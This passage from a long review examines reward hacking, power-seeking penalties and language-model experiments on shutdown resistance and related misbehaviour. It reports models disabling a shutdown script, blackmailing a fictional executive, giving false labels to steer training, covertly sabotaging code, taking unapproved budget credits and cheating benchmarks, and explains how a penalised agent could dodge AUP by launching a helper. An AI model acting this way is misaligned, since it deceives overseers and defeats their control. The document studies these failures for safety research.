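The delivery agent's developers could penalise what its tricks have in common instead of penalising them one at a time. Disabling the switch, hiding the signal and building a helper all give the agent more control over whether the round gets finished, so the developers could deduct the power it gathers from its reward. But nobody can measure power directly, so they would need a proxy, and training would then turn the proxy into a target.

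Suppose developers measure an agent's power by counting the keys it holds to doors, vans and accounts, and train it to hold fewer. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the ways such a measure can fail into four variants of Goodhart's law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises these as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure comes from ordinary error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, which is only partly related to how well they play. If the developers train many versions of the agent and keep the one with the lowest key score, they partly select for errors that happen to lower the score. Suppose real influence and the error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. A version that scores ten points below average then has, on average, only five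 points less real influence than average, so the penalty still helps, but half as much as it seems to. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest variant to beat, because statistical methods can correct for the expected error.

The correction is less reliable if huge errors are fairly common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error, and finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. In the key count, the versions that looked safest would then tend to be more influential than versions that looked slightly less safe.

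Extremal failure happens when training pushes the agent outside the range developers have observed. Agents with ten keys may well have less influence than agents with twenty. But an agent with no keys has to get staff to open every door, so it may direct more people than an agent with ten.

In causal failure, the measure and the goal are correlated, but neither causes the other. For example, agents on big jobs might receive many keys and also deal with many staff. Taking away their keys would then leave their influence over the staff intact.

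Finally, adversarial failure occurs when an agent knows about the count and games it, for example by registering its keys in a driver's name. Training against a monitor carries a similar risk, because it also rewards bad behaviour that the monitor misses.

### Attainable utility preservation

Researchers have better measures than a key count. If power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, designers can penalize an agent for changing that ability. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed such a penalty, known as AUP, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* to limit the damage from a misspecified reward. They reasoned that an agent that stays able to serve many arbitrary goals will probably stay able to serve the correct one when its designers work out what that is. Turner returned to the method in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*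 (2022).

The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on, which can be random. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the largest discounted total of *R*ᵢ that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and afterwards does its best for *R*ᵢ. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing for one step. Then

PENALTY(*s*, *a*) = sum over *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

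*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × PENALTY(*s*, *a*) / SCALE(*s*).

SCALE(*s*) is usually the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), so the penalty does not depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. *λ* sets how cautious the agent is.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. If doing nothing would lead to a shutdown, an agent that hides from its operator keeps abilities it would otherwise lose, which counts as a gain. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding.

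Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square in four of them and for saving a vase from a conveyor belt in the other. The researchers also subtracted 2 from the agent's performance, a penalty it could not observe, if it caused the side effect being tested: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting the saved vase back on the belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. The table shows which agents achieved the best available outcome. Relative reachability is an earlier method that penalises making states harder to reach.

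| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, penalising losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without planning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP with planning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AUP without planning failed on the off switch because its penalty compares acting now with doing nothing for only one step. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, and *γ* is 0.996. If the agent disables the switch now, it can collect 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so the formula gives 249 for inaction. The penalty is only 1, although an agent that kept doing nothing would soon be shut off permanently. The planning version compares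 acting once and then idling for several steps with idling throughout, so the penalty includes most of the 250.

The penalty worked with as few as five random auxiliary rewards, which surprised the researchers. But in the off-switch grid, the agent couldn't both leave the switch alone and reach its goal, so the best outcome earned no reward. With *λ* above 1, the agents without planning never ended an episode by reaching the goal in any grid, and they left the switch alone only at those settings.

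AUP also has a loophole because its formula counts only the agent's own abilities. Suppose the delivery agent's auxiliary goals are watering plants and sorting post, and it could score 10 on each if it did nothing. Acquiring a second van would let it score 15 on each, for a penalty of 10 before scaling. A helper that obeys the agent would also raise its scores. But a helper that only delivers parcels, refuses every other request and takes nothing the agent needs would leave both scores at 10, so the penalty would be zero even though two machines now work towards the agent's goal. The agent then need not resist being switched off, because the helper would finish the deliveries.

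The agent may still incur a penalty while it builds the helper, because it could give the helper other instructions until the last moment. It avoids the penalty if it can launch a ready-made helper in a single step. Designers could try to count the abilities of everything the agent sets in motion, but they would have to decide whether that includes a driver the agent has talked into helping.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises AUP by replacing the *Q*-values with arbitrary scoring functions. It also adjusts *λ* during use, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This removes some of the guesswork in choosing *λ*, but the guarantee covers only outcomes that someone recognises as undesirable.

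### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any proxy is safe no matter how hard a system optimises it. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy and true reward are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

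In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable. It ignores the kitchen, but whenever it ranks one set of clean rooms above another, the sets differ by at least one rewarded room, and the kitchen can at most cancel that difference.

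This changes if the robot can randomise its choices. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and the kitchen, which scores 1 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. Another always cleans the attic and also cleans the bedroom one time in ten, which scores 1.1 on both. The proxy now ranks the worse policy higher.

Their main theorem generalises this. If the available policies include some policy together with every slight variation in its action probabilities, then an unhackable proxy must either rank all available policies exactly as the true reward does or treat them all as equal. A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that state (its discounted *visit count*), so value is a linear function of visit counts. Unless two such functions rise in the same direction or one is constant, some small change in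 the policy raises one and lowers the other. The theorem still applies if only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, since these sets also contain slight variations.

The result is more hopeful for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues stated that if at least two of the policies have different visit counts, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that neither copies its ranking of the policies nor treats them all as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition to require that the visit counts do not all lie on one straight line.

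The original theorem fails when there are only two policies. Suppose the delivery agent can either leave the switch alone or disable it, and the true reward favours leaving it alone. A proxy can rank the two policies correctly, reverse them or rank them equally, but none of these is the partial agreement that the theorem guaranteed. Partial agreement is possible with three policies that don't lie on a line, because a proxy can rank two of them equally and still rank the third correctly. The 2026 paper treats the mistake as a minor oversight that doesn't affect the broader conclusions of Skalse and colleagues.

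So when an agent is free to vary its behaviour slightly, a penalty on measured power-seeking is safe in this strict sense only if the penalised reward ranks policies exactly as the designers would. This standard is very demanding. It counts a dishwashing robot's reward as hackable because solving climate change would score badly on it, even though no such robot will solve climate change by accident. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking.

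A proxy reward meets a weaker standard if the policy that maximizes it does at least as well on the true reward as some reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes this standard from Laidlaw and colleagues and proves that, under its assumptions, its repaired rewards meet it. This standard seems closer to what a developer needs to know.

### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

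The theorem on hackable proxies doesn't predict what an agent will actually do. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to do so, and conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium, "not a correctable bug". They borrow from a 1991 economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. They start from five axioms:

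- The quality of the work has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation has fewer dimensions than the quality does.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent's resources are finite.
- An agent with several tools has further dimensions of quality to get right, in proportion to the number of pairs of tools.

They also assume that the agent behaves as if it weighed each quality partly by its value to the designers and partly by its value in the evaluation, so a quality that the evaluation omits gets only part of its proper weight.

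Suppose the delivery agent has ten hours to divide between punctuality, which the developers measure, and keeping the operator informed, which they don't. The developers value both equally, and the quality of each is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the ideal split is five and five. If the agent cares equally about the developers' values and the evaluation, it gives punctuality a weight of 1 and informing the operator a weight of 0.5. The best split by those weights is eight hours on punctuality and two on informing the operator, which lowers total quality from 4.47 to 4.24, or by about 5%.

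Wang and Huang prove that this happens in general. The agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured quality, and the overall result is worse than it could be. The proof is valid, but it doesn't establish that the loss is large.

Wang and Huang write that no alignment researcher should find the axioms deniable. Most are hard to reject, but the second is more questionable than it looks, because a single evaluator could judge all of the agent's work and return one score. They reply that one score is one dimension, so it loses nearly all the information. But Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that one number can carry exactly the ranking a task needs. In the model itself, the designers' objective is a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, and an evaluator that reported this sum would cause no distortion. The argument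 therefore requires a quality that the score ignores or misjudges. There often is one, but developers have to check. For example, Wang and colleagues note that a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

The fifth axiom supports a claim about agents with many tools. If every pair of tools interacts, ten tools bring at least 55 dimensions of quality and a hundred bring at least 5,050. An evaluation budget that grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools will cover a shrinking share of these dimensions. Wang and Huang's model doesn't support their conclusion that hacking therefore gets worse without limit. In the example with square roots, measuring half of the qualities lowers the total by about 5%, while measuring one in a hundred lowers it by only 0.5%, because the designers' values then guide nearly all of the agent's effort. The loss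 would grow if developers put more and more weight on the few qualities they measure.

They also propose an index to predict, before deployment, which qualities an agent will neglect. The index fails in a simple case. If the evaluation gives punctuality a weight of 0.8 instead of 1, the index falls to 0.9, so they predict that the agent will spend less than the ideal five hours on punctuality. The agent spends about 7.6 hours, because the evaluation gives the other quality an even lower weight.

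The phrase "not a correctable bug" also doesn't apply to individual distortions. When the developers notice that the operator hears nothing, they can start measuring that too, and Wang and Huang recommend such wider measurement. Their theorem shows only that the ideal can't be reached while some quality remains unmeasured.

They also conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent will spend resources on making the evaluation itself less accurate, which would be an instrumental goal. They acknowledge that they haven't proved the conjecture.

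### How much information a safe objective needs

Most known cases of reward hacking are harmless and easy to fix. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that this will change as systems become more capable. They consider fixed objectives that are consequentialist, meaning they depend only on the outcomes an agent produces.

Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes, which makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a failure like this one after identifying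 it. But they think there are too many possible failures to list in advance, and that an agent searching for the nearest unblocked strategy will find others.

This definition of catastrophe is based on a comparison of two kinds of ignorance. A robot with an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward will rearrange the world into something people never wanted. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between these two.

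Their first theorem gives the least information about the designers' wishes that a proxy must contain to stay above the threshold. In their simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and

information needed ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*(*t* ‖ *q*).

Here *q* is the share of outcomes that are safe, *t* is the required chance of a safe result, and *p* is the chance that a given outcome is attainable. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The two distributions here are those of coins with chances *t* and *q* of landing heads. If one outcome in a thousand is safe and the designers want at least an even chance of safety, *D* is about 4 bits. The factor 1/*p* arises because the designers don't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so they have to provide for many. If *p* is one in a million, they need about 4 million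 bits.

That is only half a megabyte. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes for each outcome and millions or billions of outcomes. But picking out a safe outcome can take far less information than describing one in full. If one in a thousand outcomes is safe, about ten bits are enough, however long the full description is. Their estimate therefore requires safe outcomes to be astronomically rare among the possible ones. This may be true if most conceivable outcomes are disorder, as they suppose, but much of their argument depends on it.

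The theorem also assumes that whether one outcome is good is independent of whether any other is, but someone who objects to one blackout will object to most blackouts. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into groups, each uniformly good or bad, and argue that 1/*p* stays large. Their argument assumes that similar outcomes are attainable in the same circumstances, so that reaching a group is no easier than reaching one of its members. If designers could describe one broad, safe group that an agent can reach in almost any circumstances, *p* would be close to 1 and the multiplier would nearly disappear.

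The result applies to an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy for a fixed objective. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective as the agent works and its designers learn more. They leave open whether their result covers a model that stops learning before deployment, as many current systems do.

### Using a flawed proxy gently

Marklund and colleagues' other main result, which they call Goldilocks' law, is more encouraging. They consider an agent that is rewarded for raising the proxy but penalised for moving away from the best behaviour available without any information. However little information the designers can supply, some combination of proxy and optimisation strength improves on that starting point, provided that some of the equally promising starting behaviours are really better than others. Weak optimisation of a roughly correct proxy helps, even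 where strong optimisation of the same proxy would be catastrophic. The theorem doesn't specify which proxy to use or how strongly to optimise it. Quantilisers, which choose at random among fairly good actions, also limit optimisation.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had already measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and optimised language models against a proxy of it. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve fitted

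*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, and *α* and *β* depend on the size of the proxy model and its training data. With natural logarithms, the score peaks at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1), so a smaller *β* lets developers optimise for longer before the true score drops. Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

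*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, although a simple quadratic in *d* fits about equally well. Correcting for the models' tendency to write long answers didn't prevent overoptimization and may have worsened it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but identified no explicit law for its effect.

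The hump isn't universal either. Wahi observes that a proxy that is always too high by the same amount still ranks everything correctly, so choosing by it does no harm. Wahi also reports that, without any retraining, a revised prompt raised the pass rate for a system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary the judge favoured, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

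These curves concern the quality of text, so they are not a guide to how hard to train against a measure of power-seeking. They suggest checking real influence independently during training, and stopping when that influence no longer falls along with the measure.

### The step to instrumental goals

None of these results shows that a flawed proxy leads to shutdown resistance or the pursuit of resources. Wang and Huang's agent only neglects things, and the cleaning robot leaves a kitchen dirty. Skalse and colleagues mention the argument that power-seeking could make even slight errors in the reward catastrophic, but add that nobody has rigorously established it.

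A flawed proxy can weaken or strengthen an instrumental goal. Once the delivery agent has earned its reward by scanning all ten parcels at the depot, it has no more reason to disable the switch than it had under the sign error. But if the agent could earn more by scanning the same parcels repeatedly, it would lose reward at every step it was off, so the flaw would give it a stronger reason to stay on than the correct reward does.

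The extra step is therefore to show that, for the goal the agent has actually learned, the benefits of avoiding shutdown outweigh the drawbacks. Marklund and colleagues' model can't be used to show this, because it includes no operator who could interrupt the agent. The agent chooses a policy once, and an outcome follows.

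## What tests on language models show about removal

Experiments on language models usually include an operator, often simulated, who can interrupt the system. Researchers can reword an instruction or retrain the model, then count how often it still misbehaves. The meaning of a lower count depends on why the model misbehaved. The behaviour may have been instrumental, but the model may also have misread its instructions or imitated a fictional character, in which case better wording or better examples would be an ordinary correction.

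### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an independent lab, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, which each model fetched one at a time by running a small program. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script, so a model that allowed the shutdown could not finish the list. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems, for instance after disabling the script. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

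The prompts in those runs did not tell the models to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when the prompt explained that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% when the prompt gave the shutdown instruction priority over "literally any other instruction".

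In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda looked for the cause by running a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter measure. A run counted as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem, so even trying to save its answers counted as non-compliance. Gemini complied in 7% of runs without an instruction about shutdown and in 84% with one. When they told it that shutdown took precedence over everything else and that it should comply by continuing to request problems, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It did so again when they told it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same wording worked on o3 and o4-mini.

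A participant in BlueDot's one-week AI safety project sprint repeated the comparison on o4-mini with Palisade's software. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instruction and in none of 100 with Google DeepMind's. A hundred runs can't rule out rare resistance, since a model that resists 1% of the time would have a 37% chance of not resisting in any of them.

In the most useful experiment for the structural argument, Rajamanoharan and Nanda returned to the original wording but moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. Staying on no longer helped with the task, and the resistance disappeared without a clearer instruction. LeCun expected the same of a robot that has already brought the coffee. The result counts against the idea that these models value survival for its own sake.

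But the result could also mean that Gemini simply misunderstood the task. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. It failed less often when given an advance instruction, but 89% of those failures included this reasoning. In the discussion under the post, one participant compared the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player might reasonably treat the announcement as part of the puzzle. A model that reasons this way doesn't see itself as defying its operator, and it has no puzzle left to solve once it has submitted its answers.

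Others in the same discussion disagreed about what to conclude. One commenter thought "ambiguity" was the wrong diagnosis, because the models had apparently recognised that staying on would help but had given explicit instructions more weight. If so, instructions could suppress each harmful means separately without affecting the reasoning that leads to it. A second commenter distinguished "narrow" instrumental convergence, in which a model has reason to stay on because a shutdown would interrupt its present task, from a "general" tendency to self-preservation built in by training, and thought the narrow kind was enough to explain the results. The first commenter answered that the argument had never depended on the general kind, since a model could work out afresh in every session that staying on was useful.

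That answer is right about the argument, but the source of the goal matters for the remedy. If the goal comes from the prompt, the developer can put a limit in the same prompt, as was done in these experiments. A goal acquired in training might override such a limit. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere, and they think the test is too sensitive to wording to measure a mild preference for survival.

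Chin (2026) reports in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that Palisade also found models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again. This could reflect either a wish to survive or an effort to finish the test, since a permanent shutdown rules out finishing it later, while a temporary one may not.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* warns against drawing conclusions about catastrophe from this work. Schlatter and colleagues used a single task in which resisting did no significant harm, and most of the stubborn resistance came from one of the thirteen models. The paper suggests that the other twelve models' results could count as evidence against widespread shutdown resistance.

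### Making the shortcut useless

A better test of whether a behaviour is instrumental would change how useful the behaviour is and keep everything else the same. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) did this with seven simulated office tasks. In one, a model has to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget. It can scale the service down and request more money, or it can take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, it has to save the results of a training run before a cost-control system stops it. The official way is to export the results or ask for an extension, and the shortcut is to tamper with the controls.

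Ten models attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs, about 5%. The table shows the rates for six of the eight conditions.

| Condition | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| The same as the first, but the rule is vague | 6.7% |
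| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

The two conditions with a permitted shortcut give the clearest comparison, because they differ only in whether the shortcut helps. Models almost never took the shortcut when it didn't help. This is good evidence that the behaviour was instrumental, although taking a permitted shortcut isn't disobedience. When the rules forbade the shortcut, models took it far more often if the official route was blocked. A review of the transcripts confirmed a shortcut in 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of those the model had tried the official route first.

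Telling the models that success was critical made no difference, which is consistent with the inequality *d* × *V* > *c*. The official route was open in that condition, so the shortcut hardly raised the chance of success and *d* was close to zero. A more important task should mean a larger *V*, and so a stronger reason to break the rules, but *d* × *V* stays small when *d* is near zero. A better test would combine critical stakes with a blocked route, which none of the eight conditions did.

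Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts. In one run with a blocked route, GPT-5.5 reported that the budget was still short and left the task unfinished. So at least some current models can have an instrumental reason to break a rule without acting on it. The evidence for each model is limited because each attempted only 21 runs with a blocked route. A model that took the shortcut in one of every ten such runs, on average, would still have an 11% chance of taking none in 21.

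Instructions helped here too, but less than in the maths test. In a follow-up, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when a route was blocked. Reminding the models of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. Most of the remaining cases involved the budget task, where a transfer still solved the problem immediately. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that their tasks are short and have no live users, and that behaviour alone doesn't confirm the convergence thesis.

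In 2025, He and colleagues built an earlier benchmark, InstrumentalEval, to find out whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues class it as a mixed test of what models can do and what they tend to do. Comparisons between training methods are also hard to interpret, because commercial models trained by different methods usually differ in size, data and safety training too.

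### Blackmail and how Anthropic trained it away

Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known experiments of this kind in 2025, which Chin summarises. They put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email and gave each an ordinary business goal. Each model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways of achieving the goal. Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the shutdown. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of its later work, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. Instructing the models not to blackmail anyone lowered the rates, but not to zero.

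The models' reasoning often looks instrumental. One model, assigned the goal of serving American interests, wrote that decommissioning would end its ability to do so. But Anthropic's researchers came to favour a different explanation. In a longer technical post with the same title, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of conversations and did not cover tool use. On their account, a model given the emails relied instead on what it had learned from ordinary text, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and acted as an AI in such a story would.

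Two results suggest that how readily a model acts on instrumental reasoning depends heavily on the examples it has learned from. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude. Changing the name doesn't change how useful it is for the AI to stay on, so the structural argument doesn't predict the difference. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the bad behaviour, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Neither result rules out instrumental reasoning, since a character in a story can reason instrumentally too.

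Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests. The average rate of harmful choices across three scenarios (blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also gave ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1%.

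They then got the same result with 3 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) instead of 85 million, using conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The model never practised refusing a temptation of its own. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, as the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

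The two methods differed more outside the tested scenarios. Training on near copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, where the model trained on advice did better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included near copies, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such narrow training can make problems harder to detect without making the model much safer. According to the summary, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test.

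The improvements also survived further reinforcement learning in a smaller experiment, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour. Rewarding the model for finishing long tasks would be a harder test, because the incentive should return there if the structural argument is right. Anthropic has used the new methods in every production model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, which is some evidence that the improvements survive ordinary training. The researchers don't expect the methods to stop a model from exploiting faulty rewards.

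### Failures found after the blackmail fix

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other kinds of failure in simulated work: covertly altering code, helping users commit fraud, mislabelling transcripts, and coaching people to disclose confidential information. Chin takes these failures as a sign that the motive behind the blackmail had returned in another form.

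The evidence that one behaviour replaced another is weak. The researchers looked for failures in new scenarios and with models from six companies, and many of those models had never had Anthropic's training against blackmail. They did not compare the same model before and after the fix. Helping a user hide a fraud is also a poor example of an AI protecting its own goals, because the model is doing what it was asked to do.

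The mislabelling experiment is more informative because the researchers could change a single sentence of the prompt. A model had to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript the other AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of cases. When the prompt said that they would use the opposite label for this purpose, it gave the wrong label in 3%. The transcripts and the correct answer were the same in both cases, so the false labels were mostly meant to influence training. This resembles goal-content integrity, except that the protected values could belong to other models.

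Lynch and colleagues next tried a stricter definition of compliance. False labels became much rarer, but several Claude models now declined to give any label, while Opus 4.8 mostly gave the correct one. Declining looks like a harmless case of the nearest unblocked strategy, since it keeps the correct label out of the training data, as a false label does. Anthropic's rules allow a model to decline, and the developers lost a label but were not misled. When the researchers added an explicit option to decline under the original definition, some models still chose the false label in a minority of cases. The transcripts concerned values that Claude models tend to hold strongly, so we can infer little from the results about how other companies' models would compare.

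In the experiment on altering code, a fictional manager overruled the model's objections to a project and restricted where it could post. Gemini 3.1 Pro then secretly undermined the project in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it reasoned that cancelling the work openly would alert the team, who would restart it. Ten of the other eleven models never acted covertly, though all of them sometimes intervened openly without permission. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini voiced a suspicion that it was being tested, so its behaviour may not carry over to real work.

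Agents have also broken rules outside simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR concluded that they had mainly been trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Training against ten failures

The broadest evidence for ordinary correction comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, reward hacking and power-seeking, out of small language models. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one processor, and tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks. A method failed if it clearly lowered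 the model's scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures. Anthropic reports that, for deception, these methods closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the best human proposal. The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers had no chance to test and revise their ideas.

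Chen and colleagues also tested the top method for each of the ten failures on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and in every case it beat the untrained model. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced nearly all the failures in simulated conversations with an automated auditor. When the agents optimised against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, and the repair was similarly narrow with the near copies of the blackmail scenario.

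For instrumental goals, however, the power-seeking result is less relevant than its name suggests. The benchmarks penalised a model for covertly acquiring things or causing harm for a "gratuitous advantage", meaning one the task doesn't require. The model was Llama-3.2-3B, small by current standards, and the audits lasted at most five turns, so securing resources for later would have been little use. The study therefore shows that training can remove a disposition to grab power needlessly, but not what would happen if the model needed that power to finish a long job.

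The agents also sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts and excluded those attempts. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark. The first version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. A later version is more cautious. Its title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

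A model may also behave well in a test because it recognises the test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, reported in 2025 that training o3 and o4-mini against covert rule-breaking made it much rarer but did not eliminate it. They also found that the trained models recognised evaluations more often, which makes it hard to know how much of the improvement would remain in ordinary use.

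### Outweighing an incentive or removing it

The experiments that changed only the usefulness of a behaviour support the structural view. Models stopped using the office shortcut when it no longer helped, and they changed their false labels when the consequences were reversed. The advice training supports the case for ordinary correction, because it nearly eliminated blackmail and improved behaviour in a separate audit without changing the test scenario. The original rates of blackmail and shutdown resistance don't show which view is right, since instrumental reasoning, confusion and imitation could each have produced them.

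These findings are compatible. An instruction or a better set of values raises *c* but leaves the gain *d* × *V* unchanged, so the incentive remains but no longer determines what the model does. Moving the shutdown to the end of the maths test instead reduced the gain to zero.

As tasks become longer and more valuable, a model that treats a rule as a penalty should eventually break it, while a model that treats it as a prohibition should keep following it. To find out which kind of rule a model has learned, researchers would have to start with one that has stopped resisting shutdown and steadily increase what it loses by being switched off, without changing its instructions.

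## Making an agent indifferent to shutdown or unsure of its goal

Instead of outweighing an agent's reason to resist shutdown, some researchers have looked for designs in which that reason never arises. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave this work its vocabulary. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they set at least four requirements:

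- The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It must not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the damage.
- It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it and shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents.

They doubted that penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button would achieve this, because the agent would still gain by searching for a deception that the penalty didn't cover. They compared such penalties to fixing a bread-burning toaster by adding a cooler to counteract the heater.

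To make the problem precise, they studied a single shutdown button. The agent should pursue its normal goal unless somebody presses the button, in which case it should shut down. It should have no reason to prevent or cause a press, and any new agents it builds should obey the button too.

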